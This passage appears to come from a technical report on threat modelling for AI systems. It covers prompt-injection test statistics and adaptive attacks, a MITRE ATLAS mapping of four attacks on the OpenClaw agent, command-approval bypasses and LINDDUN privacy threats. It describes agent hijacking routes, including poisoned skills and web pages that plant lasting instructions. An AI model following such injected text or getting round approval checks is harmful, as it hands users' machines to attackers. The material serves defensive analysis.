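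The first row of the table is also puzzling because the success rate of direct jailbreaks fell by 60 percentage points, even though these attacks normally come from the user and both controls act on retrieved text. Perhaps the testers sent these prompts as emails too, or the new system prompt contained more than the tags. If an unreported change reduced the success of direct jailbreaks, it may also have contributed to the improvements in the other rows.

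Testing each control separately would settle the matter. The team already has results for no controls and for both, so it would need only two more rounds of 150 attempts. Results from Shi and colleagues show why this is worth doing. They defended Gemini with extra training against injected instructions and with a warning, placed at the end of the prompt, not to expose private information. On one calendar task, their most effective automated attack succeeded 100% of the time with neither defence, 94.6% with the training alone, 10.8% with the warning alone and 6.2% with both. Anyone who saw only the first and last figures might have put the money into training. (Even this comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the trained model was also a newer version of Gemini.)

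A chatbot can also achieve a low attack success rate by failing to do its real work. One that ignored every email would score 0%. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports two further figures: how often the system completes the user's task during an attack, and how often it does so without one. The chatbot study doesn't report either figure.

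After the retest, the likelihood score dropped from 4 to 2 and the risk from critical to medium. The framework's likelihood scale depends on the skill and tools an attack requires, and it has no rule for converting a success rate into a score. The new score of 2 is the assessors' judgement, and Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that other analysts might score differently.

### How to read the 15%

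Fifteen per cent of 150 attempts is 22.5, so the published figures must be rounded. Even an exact count would give only an estimate of the true success rate, since another 50 prompts of the same kind would have given a somewhat different result. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If the test were repeated many times, 95% of the ranges calculated this way would contain the true rate.

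The textbook formula for the interval works badly in small tests. If no attack succeeds, it gives a range of zero width, as if the team had proved that attacks never work. *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, cited here as *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), warns against it for this reason among others. The Wilson interval avoids the problem. For a measured rate p in n attempts, its two ends are

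(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares it with other methods on yes-or-no results. With only 15 items, the Wilson interval contained the true value 96% of the time, while the bootstrap, a popular method that repeatedly resamples the data, managed 69%.

The Wilson interval for 15% of 150 attempts is about 10% to 22%, but this is too narrow because repeated runs of the same prompt are not independent. If all three runs of each prompt always gave the same result, the study would effectively have 50 attempts, and the interval would be 8% to 27%. Under the same cautious assumption, the interval for the original 80% is 67% to 89%, so chance can't explain the fall.

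The result for the predicted threat is much less precise, because it rests on ten prompts. If each prompt counts as one attempt, the success rate for indirect injection was between 44% and 92% before the fix and between 2% and 40% after it. The fix very probably helped, but the company would still not know whether one in fifty such attacks gets through or two in five. By the same formula, Claude Opus 5's record as a browser agent, with no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

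Attackers can also try again. The study doesn't report how many prompts worked at least once in three tries. The 22 or 23 successes might have come from as few as 8 prompts or as many as 23, which is between 16% and 46% of the prompts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, criticise a comparison in which one jailbreaking method scored 89% and another 31%, because the first score counted the best of 392 responses to each request and the second counted a single response. Even a weak attack looks strong with enough tries. One that works 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries (1 − 0.99³⁹²).

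Data from a public hacking platform show the same effect with real people. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts to break 30 language model challenges. Under 2% of the attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 49% of the challenges they took on. A company whose chatbot reads email from strangers should plan around the success rate over repeated attempts, unless it can limit how often someone may write.

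Mistakes in judging success matter too, especially when the true rate is low. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relationship as

measured rate = (T × true rate) + (F × (1 − true rate))

where T is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and F is the share of failures that the judge wrongly counts as successes. Suppose the chatbot's two reviewers caught every real success but also flagged one harmless response in twenty. A true rate of 10.5% would then appear as 15%. The study doesn't report how often the reviewers disagreed, which would have given some idea of the size of this error.

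### When the attacker can revise the attack

A confidence interval applies to future attacks only if they resemble the ones in the test, and a determined attacker will look for different ones. In an adaptive attack, the attacker tries a message on the defended system, observes what happens and revises the message. The 50 test prompts predate the chatbot's new controls, so none could have been designed to get round those controls.

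Google DeepMind's experience with Gemini is a close parallel. A fixed set of 1,799 attack prompts used by Shi and colleagues succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 but only 18% against the specially trained Gemini 2.5. They then let automated attackers work against the new model directly. The best of these succeeded 53.6% of the time on an email task and reached the 94.6% already mentioned on the calendar task. They write that without this second round, they would have concluded that the model was much more robust than it was.

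Other studies have found similar gaps. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested agents built on an October 2024 version of Claude. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time, while the strongest attack its testers developed for that model worked 81% of the time. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) has the result most relevant to the chatbot. Two defences that mark or frame text in the prompt, much as the chatbot's tags do, let through as few as 1% of fixed attacks but more than 95% of adaptive ones.

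The gap is not always so large. He and colleagues averaged the success rates of the most successful attack against each of several defences. On one small model, the average rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of the chatbot's model, it rose by 11.5 percentage points. Even these figures may exaggerate the effect of adapting, because the fixed attacks covered 420 cases and the adaptive ones only 40, which the researchers had drawn from cases already known to be vulnerable.

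Recent models also resist attacks far better. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 resisted every attack in a fixed set written by people, and GPT-Red, which could revise its attacks, succeeded less than 4% of the time in the same kind of scenario. However, GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so an unfamiliar attacker might do better.

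An adaptive attack may fail because the attack itself is poor. On Gemini's calendar task, one of the three automated methods never succeeded, while another had a 94.6% success rate. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method of training agents to resist injection, reports an adaptive attack that made no progress because the attacking program never got a useful signal to learn from. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to fixed attacks. The chatbot's 15% should likewise be taken to apply only to the attacks that were tested.

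Fixed tests are still useful. Shi and colleagues compared adaptive and fixed versions of three attacks against eight defences, and the fixed version did better in 8 of the 24 combinations. A fixed set also allows a fair comparison between two versions of a system, because the attacks stay the same.

### What scanners and people each find

An automated scanner is essentially a large fixed test. Garak, which NVIDIA maintains, collects known attack techniques and can try far more of them than a person could. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives NVIDIA 0% for open-ended testing by outsiders. That criterion requires qualified experts to look for kinds of risk that nobody had considered, so cataloguing more examples of known weaknesses doesn't meet it.

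Microsoft's automated tool PyRIT can rewrite a prompt in many variations, run multi-step attack strategies and score the responses, rather than only replay a list. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) reports that PyRIT allowed the company's red team, which attacks its products to find weaknesses, to add automated support to what had been purely manual work.

The evidence on whether people or programs are better attackers is mixed. In data from Mulla and colleagues, users who automated at least some of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. But users chose their own approach, and those who could write attack programs may already have been more skilled. Manual attackers were often faster on challenges that required creative reasoning. Nasr and colleagues found that people did better on a selected set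 of defended systems, where human participants succeeded in 100% of cases and the automated search in 69%. The human figure combines the results of more than 500 entrants in a competition, a much larger effort than most companies could arrange.

GPT-Red has since beaten human attackers at finding injections in scenarios from a 2025 competition. But the scenario and the attacker's goal were given in advance, and deciding what to attack is a large part of a red team's work. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still think of situations or classes of attack that the program would miss.

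Competitions also produce attacks that other teams can reuse. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports more than 250,000 attempts by over 400 people against 13 leading models. At least one attack succeeded against every model. Attacks that beat the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones too, but the reverse was rare. A team with a small model like the chatbot's could therefore learn a lot from attacks developed against stronger models.

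The test prompts must still suit the application. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) gives the example of a banking chatbot, for which a success rate means little unless the test prompts concern banking. For a chatbot that reads customers' emails, the team could run a scanner after every change to the prompt or model, and bring in human testers when the chatbot gains a new tool or source of data. The team can then add any new attacks the testers find to the scanner, so that later versions are tested against them automatically.

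## The OpenClaw incidents mapped with MITRE ATLAS

The chatbot study started with a predicted threat and tested it. Analysts can also start with attacks that have already worked, identify the steps they share, and put controls at those steps. In February 2026 MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, did this for four attacks on OpenClaw, an AI agent that had become popular only weeks before. MITRE described the attacks using its own threat catalogue, ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems).

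### How ATLAS is organised

ATLAS has the same layout as ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. As CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* explains, each column is a tactic, meaning an attacker's goal, such as getting into a system or stealing passwords. The techniques in the column are ways of achieving that goal, and some have sub-techniques. For example, prompt injection is a technique under the execution tactic, and indirect prompt injection is one of its sub-techniques. ATLAS also links techniques to controls, listed as mitigations. Its case studies break documented attacks into steps and match each step to a technique.

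Fourteen of the 16 tactics come from ATT&CK, because an intruder approaching an AI system through a network behaves much like any other intruder. The other two concern the model itself. AI Model Access covers how much access an attacker has to the model, from sending queries to holding a full copy. AI Attack Staging covers preparing an attack on the model. Microsoft's red team used both in a 2020 exercise. By repeatedly querying an internal model that allocated cloud resources, the team built a working copy, which it then used to find requests that the real model would wrongly approve.

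Each technique also has a maturity label, which records how strong the evidence for it is. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three:

- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red team exercise or demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- **Realized:** an attacker has used it in a real incident.

MITRE introduced the labels in September 2025, in a release with 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies. CyberDefenders counted 16 tactics, about 101 techniques (about 170 with sub-techniques) and 57 case studies in the release of 27 May 2026. The list of techniques and sub-techniques had grown by about half in eight months. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) credits a project with 16 companies for more than 45 new techniques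 and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. According to the same source, MITRE now updates ATLAS every month.

A threat model based on ATLAS should therefore record which release the team used. Names change as well as numbers. In September 2025, for example, ATLAS renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation".

### Four attacks in ten days

OpenClaw is open-source software that people run on their own computers. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes how it connects a language model to messaging apps, files, a web browser and the command line. A program called the gateway checks who is connecting and passes messages between the parts. Users can extend the agent with skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that other people publish on a site called ClawHub. The software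 came out in November 2025 as Clawdbot, became Moltbot in January 2026 after a trademark dispute, and was renamed OpenClaw on 29 January. Within weeks, more than 100,000 people had starred it on the code-sharing site GitHub.

In the first of the four attacks, which MITRE (2026) dates to 25 January, a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces exposed on the public internet. The researcher could read the login details of connected services from the agent's configuration file. The researcher could also make the agent run its skills by typing into the chat window, which led to full control of its container, the isolated environment in which it ran. But "hundreds" may overstate the number of interfaces open to attack. Vectra AI's *From Clawdbot to OpenClaw* points out that a visible interface can still require a login, and MITRE doesn't report how many did.

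In the next day's case, researchers published a poisoned skill with a hidden prompt that led the agent to run code on the user's computer. They also exploited flaws in the skill site's API to make the skill look trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads in an hour. It is unclear from MITRE's summary whether these downloads were real or the researchers had inflated the count.

The one-click takeover followed on 1 February. If a user opened a link to a malicious page, the page could use their browser to reach the gateway, change the agent's configuration and run commands on the computer, outside the container. The flaw is publicly listed as CVE-2026-25253. According to *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026), it affected versions before 2026.1.29, so users could protect themselves by updating.

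On 3 February the security company HiddenLayer showed how a web page could give an attacker lasting remote control of an OpenClaw agent. The page contained an indirect prompt injection that made the model run a script. The script added the attacker's instructions to the agent's future system prompts, and the agent then took further commands from a remote server.

### From four attacks to one graph

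MITRE published its report six days later. It matched the steps of each attack to ATLAS techniques in more detail than the summaries suggest. PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy of ATLAS data, lists ten steps for the exposed-interfaces case alone. MITRE then combined the four cases in an attack graph, a diagram of which steps can lead to which. The paths of two attacks meet where they use the same technique.

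*MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) calls the techniques that attackers rely on "chokepoint techniques". MITRE's report names three common ones: direct or indirect prompt injection, the use of the agent's tools, and changes to the agent's configuration. It recommends using the most frequent techniques to set priorities.

An attack has to complete every step on its path, so blocking one step is enough to stop it. A control on a step that several attacks share stops all of them. It may also stop attacks nobody has thought of yet, because an attacker who finds a new way in may still need the same later step. This matters for an agent like OpenClaw because every messaging app or skill the user adds gives attackers another way in.

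A simplified graph shows how a team could use this. The exposed interfaces allowed two separate attacks, so the four cases give five routes:

| Route | Steps, in order |
|---|---|
| Chat takeover | Open interface → prompt → tool call → control of the container |
| Credential theft | Open interface → configuration file → stolen logins |
| Poisoned skill | Installed skill → prompt → tool call → code runs on the computer |
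| One-click takeover | Link → changed configuration → commands run on the computer |
| Hostile web page | Page → prompt → tool call → planted instructions → remote control |

The prompt and the tool call are each on three routes, and the open interface is on two. If the team can implement only one control, it should protect the tool call, because ordinary software can block a tool from running whatever the prompt contains.

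Credential theft and the one-click takeover would still be possible. They share no step, so the team needs two more controls. Taking the interface off the public internet stops the credential theft and adds a second barrier against the chat takeover. Installing the update stops the one-click takeover. This graph needs at least three controls. It has no chokepoint in the strict sense, because no single step lies on every route, and attackers may be able to avoid even a frequently used technique.

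Relying on a shared control also creates a single point of failure. Suppose an approval rule for tool calls stops nine attacks in ten on each of the three routes it protects. Anyone who bypasses the rule reopens all three. Adding a second control that also stops nine in ten would reduce the attacker's success rate to one in a hundred, but only if the two controls fail for unrelated reasons, which is probably not the case for two text filters built on the same model.

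### What MITRE recommends, and where it has no answer

MITRE's table lists 14 techniques with the mitigations for each. These seven show the range:

| Technique | Mitigations listed |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Guardrails; restricted tool use on untrusted data |
| Compromised add-on software | Limits on tool permissions |
| Poisoned memory or conversation | Guardrails; activity logs; memory hardening; separation of the agent's components; limits on the agent's permissions |
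| Theft of data through the agent's tools | Human approval; guardrails; restricted tool use on untrusted data |
| Malicious link | Still under investigation |
| Escape from the container | Still under investigation |
| Changed agent configuration | Still under investigation |

Guardrails, which screen what goes into and comes out of a model, appear beside six of the 14 techniques, more than any other mitigation. Restricted tool use comes next with five. These counts alone don't show which mitigation to adopt first, because the table doesn't indicate how well each one works. Guardrails may fail against adaptive attacks, as the prompt-marking defences did in tests by Nasr and colleagues. Restricted tool use is more dependable because software outside the model can enforce it, for instance by refusing to send files once the agent has read an untrusted web page. However, such restrictions make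 the agent less useful.

The three entries without a mitigation are the main steps of the one-click takeover: the link, the changed configuration and the escape from the container. Changing the configuration is also one of the three techniques that MITRE singled out as common, so a team that followed the advice to start with common techniques would find no mitigation listed for one of them. A later copy of the data in PromptRiskDB shows no mitigation for another technique from the same case, exploiting a flaw to get round security software.

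An update that fixed the flaw behind the one-click takeover was available to OpenClaw's users before MITRE published its report. The ATLAS catalogue has a gap in covering such fixes, because its mitigations mostly concern models and agents, while the takeover began with a fairly ordinary web flaw that needed an ordinary software fix.

### How much four cases can support

All four cases came from security researchers. PromptRiskDB labels the HiddenLayer case an exercise, and MITRE describes the poisoned skill as a proof of concept. Researchers look for new and striking attacks rather than the profitable ones criminals look for, so a technique common in these four demonstrations may be rare in real attacks. With only four cases, one more could also change which techniques look common.

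MITRE proposes the maturity label as a stand-in for real-world likelihood. It labels the supply-chain techniques and the theft of data through tools "realized", and the others "demonstrated". This helps separate proven attacks from speculation, but one real incident is enough for "realized", so the label doesn't show how often a technique has been used. The label also applies to the technique in general, while the likelihood for a particular company depends on factors such as whether its employees may install skills.

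The analysis depends heavily on which attacks the graph includes, as a real malicious skill shows. Suwansathit and colleagues describe a skill on ClawHub that supposedly provided financial data. According to its instructions, the user first had to install a helper program, which was malware. The agent passed this on, and a user who trusted the agent would install the program themselves. The attack needed no tool call, so a control on tool calls would not have stopped it. It would add a sixth route to the worked graph, from the skill to the agent's advice to the user.

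MITRE also had to add seven techniques to ATLAS to describe the four cases. Its report calls them unique to OpenClaw, but also says they had all been demonstrated or used elsewhere. The second statement is more plausible, since malicious links and container escapes are much older than OpenClaw. PromptRiskDB's entry for bypassing security software has an ATT&CK number, so that technique was in ATT&CK, the older catalogue, before MITRE added it to ATLAS.

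However, the September 2025 release had already added entries for poisoned agent memory, changed agent configurations, login details stored in those configurations, and data theft through an agent's tools, all of which appear in MITRE's OpenClaw table. A team using ATLAS in January would therefore have had names for many of the steps. It would have needed ATT&CK or a conventional review of the web interface to cover the one-click takeover as well.

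Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) provide a different kind of test in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*. An assessor scores each of a project's controls from 0 to 3, using evidence such as configuration files and security scans. A program then uses ATLAS's links between techniques and mitigations to score each technique's feasibility, also from 0 to 3. They ran the method on five open-source AI projects, raised the same group of controls to the top score in each, and ran it again.

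Many techniques became less feasible. For KServe, the number of techniques in the lowest band rose from two to nine, and the overall index fell from 198 to 184. Another project's index fell from 324 to 266. But the score of the most dangerous technique didn't change, because it depended on controls outside the group.

The general improvement is weak evidence for the approach, because Huang and colleagues designed the calculation so that a stronger control could never make a technique more feasible, and nobody attacked the projects. The unchanged worst case is more useful to a planner because it illustrates how a few widely shared controls can improve the results for most threats on a list while leaving one serious route, which is all an attacker needs, as open as before.

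*Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues in which users and developers discuss OpenClaw's security. It groups the 543 mitigations they suggested into seven strategies and concludes that a safe installation needs several layers of defence.

### The community's own threat model

While MITRE worked backwards from attacks, OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, a community-maintained draft, starts from the software's design. It covers six data flows and five trust boundaries, including those where messages enter and where tools run. It lists 22 threats under ATLAS tactics and rates 13 of them for likelihood and impact. It gives top priority to direct prompt injection, malicious skills and credential theft.

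The contributors give more detail than a general catalogue can. They record that ClawHub scans new skills for known patterns of abuse, that new ways of disguising code can defeat the scan, and that installed skills run with the agent's own privileges. One of their two most urgent recommendations is to run skills in a sandbox, which would directly address that last weakness. MITRE's table lists only a general limit on tool permissions for the same threat.

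The document also describes three attack chains. In the first, a malicious skill steals credentials, much like the poisoned skill in MITRE's report. The second starts with a hostile web page, as HiddenLayer's attack did, but ends with stolen data instead of lasting remote control. In the third, a prompt injection gets through the approval system and runs commands on the computer. None of the chains covers the exposed interfaces or the one-click takeover.

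The contributors give memory and configuration little attention compared with MITRE. None of the six data flows involves either. The contributors recommend checking the configuration for tampering, but only as a medium-term task, and they haven't rated the corresponding threat, one of nine without a rating. MITRE found that configuration changes were common and warned that OpenClaw stores text from websites, users and skills in the same memory, without recording how much to trust each source.

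The links to ATLAS are also loose. The contributors match their 22 threats to only nine techniques, and none of these are agent techniques that MITRE added in September 2025. They file the running of unauthorised commands under "Erode AI Model Integrity", although the commands harm the computer and leave the model unchanged. Anyone who used that label to look up mitigations would probably find the wrong ones. A smaller problem is that credential theft and unauthorised commands both have medium likelihood and critical impact, but the overall risk is critical for one and high for the other.

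The project's rules for reporting vulnerabilities are narrower than the threat model. They exclude exposure to the public internet, as well as prompt injections that don't get past any other boundary. These exclusions are reasonable for a list of bugs, since the developers can't patch a user's network settings or the underlying model. But a company that runs OpenClaw has to deal with both risks, so it would be a mistake to treat the project's list of accepted bugs as a list of its own threats.

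### What 470 reported flaws add

Suwansathit and colleagues studied a much larger body of evidence, the 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. They sorted the advisories by the part of the system that contained the flaw and compared the full set with a snapshot from February.

| Part of the system | February 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 40 (21.1%) | 121 (25.7%) |
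| Messaging channels | 35 (18.4%) | 119 (25.3%) |
| Command approval | 46 (24.2%) | 77 (16.4%) |
| Tool dispatch | 40 (21.1%) | 69 (14.7%) |
| Container boundary | 17 (8.9%) | 39 (8.3%) |
| Skills and plug-ins | 7 (3.7%) | 28 (6.0%) |
| Text the model reads | 5 (2.6%) | 11 (2.3%) |
| Other parts | 0 | 6 (1.3%) |

Only 2.3% of the advisories concern the text that the model reads, which is where prompt injection takes effect, although MITRE found prompt injection to be one of the most common techniques. The counts differ because one prompt injection can be part of any number of attacks, whereas each advisory describes a separate flaw in the code. The project's reporting rules may also keep the number down, if they already excluded pure prompt injection at the time. The advisory counts are useful for identifying what the developers need to repair, but they are a poor guide to how attackers will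 get in.

The order of the table also changed quickly. Command approval had the most advisories in February but was third by April, even though its total had grown. The change may partly reflect which areas researchers chose to examine.

Command approval controls a shared step by deciding which commands the agent may run, and its 77 advisories show how such a control can fail. Suwansathit and colleagues trace three of the bypasses to the assumption that the software can determine what a command will do from its text, which the operating system sometimes interprets differently. They recommend analysing what a command would actually do or removing the layer of interpretation, because a longer list of forbidden commands would leave the assumption in place.

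The study also shows why a graph can reveal more than a list. Three flaws, none rated above high severity, combined into a complete takeover. One let an attacker choose where OpenClaw connected, another exposed the access credential during that connection, and the last let anyone with the credential rewrite the list of approved commands. Each check looked reasonable on its own, but no part of the system examined the whole path from the model's output to the command. Developers who fixed flaws strictly by individual severity could have left this path open for some time.

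Suwansathit and colleagues describe attacks in six stages. Five come from ATT&CK, and the sixth, "Context Manipulation", is one they present as having no equivalent there. In this stage, the attacker changes what the model reads so that it chooses the attacker's actions. ATLAS already covers most of this, with prompt injection under execution and poisoned memory under persistence. A separate stage is still useful because it prompts analysts to check whether each part of the system can supply text to the model. In the paper's matrix, five of the ten parts can, including the messaging channels and the skills.

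They argue that ordinary rules on tool calls aren't enough to deal with this stage, because a manipulated model produces calls that look legitimate. They propose labelling every piece of text with its origin and using that label to decide which tools the agent may use. This is a more precise version of MITRE's "restricted tool use on untrusted data", and OpenClaw's developers have already built a small part of it by labelling messages from one agent session to another to distinguish them from a user's instructions.

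Some shared weaknesses are easier to find in the code than in an attack graph. Thirteen advisories across several messaging apps had the same cause. OpenClaw let users list the people whose messages the agent would accept, but it recognised those people by names that users could change, so a stranger could take an approved person's name. The developers of each connection made this mistake separately. Suwansathit and colleagues conclude that one shared identity check, based on the permanent account numbers the apps assign, would have prevented all 13.

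## How complete a threat catalogue can be: two studies

MITRE had to add seven techniques to ATLAS before it could describe four attacks on OpenClaw. That gap was easy to see after the attacks, but estimating how many gaps remain is much harder because nobody has a complete list of threats to check a catalogue against. Researchers have tried two substitutes for such a list. Liao, Bellemans and colleagues (2026), in *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI*, applied an old privacy catalogue to a new kind of system and noted what didn't fit. Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, compared ATLAS with incident records, research papers and code repositories.

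### Seven kinds of privacy threat

Researchers at the Belgian university KU Leuven developed LINDDUN, which is named after the initials of seven types of privacy threat. As with STRIDE, the analyst draws a data flow diagram and looks for each type of threat in it. Each type divides into more specific "characteristics", which describe the conditions for the threat and come with examples.

| Type | Meaning | Possible example in a personnel chatbot |
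|---|---|---|
| Linking | Connecting pieces of data to learn more about someone | An outside AI provider combines one employee's questions into a profile |
| Identifying | Working out who someone is | Details in an anonymous question reveal who asked it |
| Non-repudiation | Being able to prove that someone said or did something | Voice recordings stop an employee from denying a sensitive request |
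| Detecting | Deducing someone's involvement by observation | The chatbot's refusal to discuss a complaint reveals that one exists |
| Data disclosure | Collecting, storing, processing or sharing too much personal data | An employee, unsure what the chatbot needs, describes a whole medical history |
| Unawareness and unintervenability | Giving people too little information about the use of their data, or too little control over it | An employee can't find out what the chatbot has stored |
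| Non-compliance | Departing from the law, standards or good practice | The firm keeps recordings without a legal basis |

LINDDUN treats non-repudiation as a threat, whereas STRIDE treats it as a property that a secure system should have. A log of every request protects the firm from an employee who denies having approved a payment, but it also exposes an employee who once asked about leave for alcohol treatment. A team needs both methods to catch both a missing log, which an analyst using STRIDE will object to, and an overly detailed one, which an analyst using LINDDUN will object to.

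### Building the extension from papers and a chatbot

Liao and colleagues looked for gaps in LINDDUN in two ways. They searched leading conferences on security, privacy and machine learning for papers from 2023 to 2026 whose abstracts mentioned both privacy and language or generative models. They then followed up references in recent surveys and added some influential papers by hand. The paper gives the total number of papers as 58 in its introduction and 65 in its description of the method.

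They sorted the attacks in these papers by who obtains the data and where it comes from. By their count, 45% of the papers concern leaks from the system to its user, for example when someone gets a model to reproduce its training data. Only 13% concern agents that pass a user's data to outside tools or other agents, which is how many companies now use these models. They also excluded papers on poisoning, model theft and backdoors, which they treated as security issues. That kept the search manageable, but it made the catalogue less likely to include privacy harms that begin with a security failure.

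The other approach was a case study, in which three threat modelling researchers drew a diagram of a personnel chatbot based on an open-source program. The chatbot answers questions such as how many days of holiday an employee has left. It checks who the user is, accepts text or speech, retrieves company documents and searches the internet. They went through the diagram with the existing version of LINDDUN and found 127 threats, which two industry practitioners reviewed.

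Three threat modelling experts then discussed the threats that LINDDUN didn't describe well, until they agreed on what to add. The result was nine new characteristics, all within three of the seven types:

- **Data disclosure** gained two. One covers intermediate data that an attacker can turn back into the original, such as the strings of numbers that represent text inside a model. The other, "fabrication", covers personal data that the system makes up and people treat as true.
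- **Unawareness and unintervenability** gained five. Four concern the difficulty of seeing, correcting or erasing personal data that is in a model's training data or that the model has invented. The fifth is interference with personal decisions.
- **Non-compliance** gained two, for the European Union's AI Act and for AI standards and good practice.

The extended catalogue also has 100 new examples. Linking, identifying, non-repudiation and detecting needed no new characteristics, and the team didn't need an eighth threat type. LINDDUN therefore seems fairly complete at its top level, and the gaps were at the lower levels, where an analyst looks for specific things to check.

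### One false promise about leave

Liao and colleagues describe a chatbot that tells an employee a holiday has been approved, then denies it in a later conversation. Suppose the employee booked flights in between. An analyst would start with the arrow from the model to the employee and ask the older data disclosure question, whether it carries more personal data than necessary. It doesn't, since employees are entitled to know whether they have leave, so the analyst could easily move on.

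The fabrication entry adds the possibility that the personal data is false, since a model can produce a plausible sentence about someone's leave without looking up the record. The new entries on correction reveal a further problem. The personnel database was right all along and the false statement exists only in a chat, so there is no record to correct. Liao and colleagues classify the case as interference with personal decisions, because the employee acted on the statement and the later denial may make the employee doubt their own memory.

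An obvious control is to have ordinary code fetch the leave status from the database and display it separately from the model's text. The firm could also keep a full log of conversations to settle disputes, but the log would contain every sensitive question the employee had asked, which recreates the non-repudiation threat. Logging only what the chatbot states about leave, and deleting it after the holiday, would be a reasonable compromise. As with the misread market figures, none of this involves an attacker.

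### Testing the extension on a multi-agent assistant

The team then tried the extended catalogue on an assistant with several agents. One runs on the user's phone or laptop and operates its apps, while others run in the cloud and query outside services. Together they book travel, order food, write messages and remember the user's preferences. Three threat modellers found 98 privacy threats, and two industry practitioners reviewed the list. Nine of the threats relied on a new characteristic. The exercise added 36 examples to the catalogue but no further characteristics.

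Liao and colleagues take the low share of new threats, about 9%, as support for extending LINDDUN instead of starting afresh. That seems right, since the old characteristics accounted for the other 89 threats. But the figure doesn't describe the whole assistant, because the team skipped interactions that the chatbot study had already covered or that were unrelated to generative AI.

They also take the lack of new characteristics as a sign that the catalogue will work for other applications. This is weaker evidence, because the modellers searched with the catalogue in front of them, everyone who took part was directly involved in the study, and nobody had drawn up an independent list of the assistant's threats. Only comparison with such lists revealed how much the student teams had missed with STRIDE. In a better test, two teams would analyse the same assistant, one with the old catalogue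 and one with the extended version, and outsiders would judge the results.

### What ATLAS lacked

Foundjem and colleagues looked for threats missing from ATLAS. Their sample has 93 items: all 26 case studies in ATLAS at the time, 12 cases from the AI Incident Database (a public collection of reports, many from the press, about harm involving AI) and 55 from research papers. They also examined about 850 machine-learning code repositories, though the paper's figures for these are inconsistent.

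They handled each source differently:

1. **Research papers.** The researchers chose 14 well-known papers and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write a broader search query. The search returned 4,820 articles, and they sampled 300 at random. GPT-4o extracted 55 distinct attack techniques from these, and the team linked the results to definitions in ATLAS and ATT&CK.
2. **Incidents.** A keyword search of the AI Incident Database returned 254 attacks. The researchers kept 18 that involved tactics or techniques from ATLAS or ATT&CK, and removing duplicates left 12.
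3. **Repositories.** They searched developers' issue reports for words such as "attack" and "vuln", and extracted 834 valid CVE numbers, the public identifiers for known software flaws.

The comparison found 26 attack scenarios that had no case study in ATLAS. These were the 12 incidents and the attacks in the 14 starting papers. The incidents include stickers on the road that could steer a Tesla into the wrong lane, a $35 million bank fraud that used a cloned voice, and a prompt injection that made Bing's chatbot reveal its instructions. One of the papers is about extracting training data from GPT-2.

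ATLAS therefore lacked examples rather than techniques. Foundjem and colleagues labelled all 26 scenarios with existing techniques, such as "craft adversarial data" and "evade ML model", and they suggest using the scenarios as additional case studies. Their abstract goes further, saying that ATLAS does not cover the theft of commercial models through their public interfaces or the leakage of memorised training data. But *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute published six months earlier, lists an ATLAS entry for each of these threats.

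A stronger finding was almost impossible because the researchers kept only incidents that matched known techniques, and so discarded any that involved an unknown one. Many of the 236 rejected reports may have had nothing to do with attacks on AI, but they were the most likely place to find a technique that ATLAS lacked.

The repositories don't reveal many AI attacks missing from ATLAS either. Denial of service was the most common type of flaw, followed by familiar programming errors such as poor input checks. The repository with the most flaws was a collection of Python tutorials. All of these flaws already had CVE numbers. They are a good reason to scan an AI product's software libraries as well as consulting ATLAS, which serves a different purpose.

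### How far to trust the matching

Some of the labels are hard to defend. Foundjem and colleagues appear to have classified a reported drone attack on fighters in Libya as "cost harvesting", which in ATLAS means running up a victim's computing bill. Their 12 incidents also include a $50 million theft from The DAO, an investment fund that ran on blockchain code. They name no AI model for that incident.

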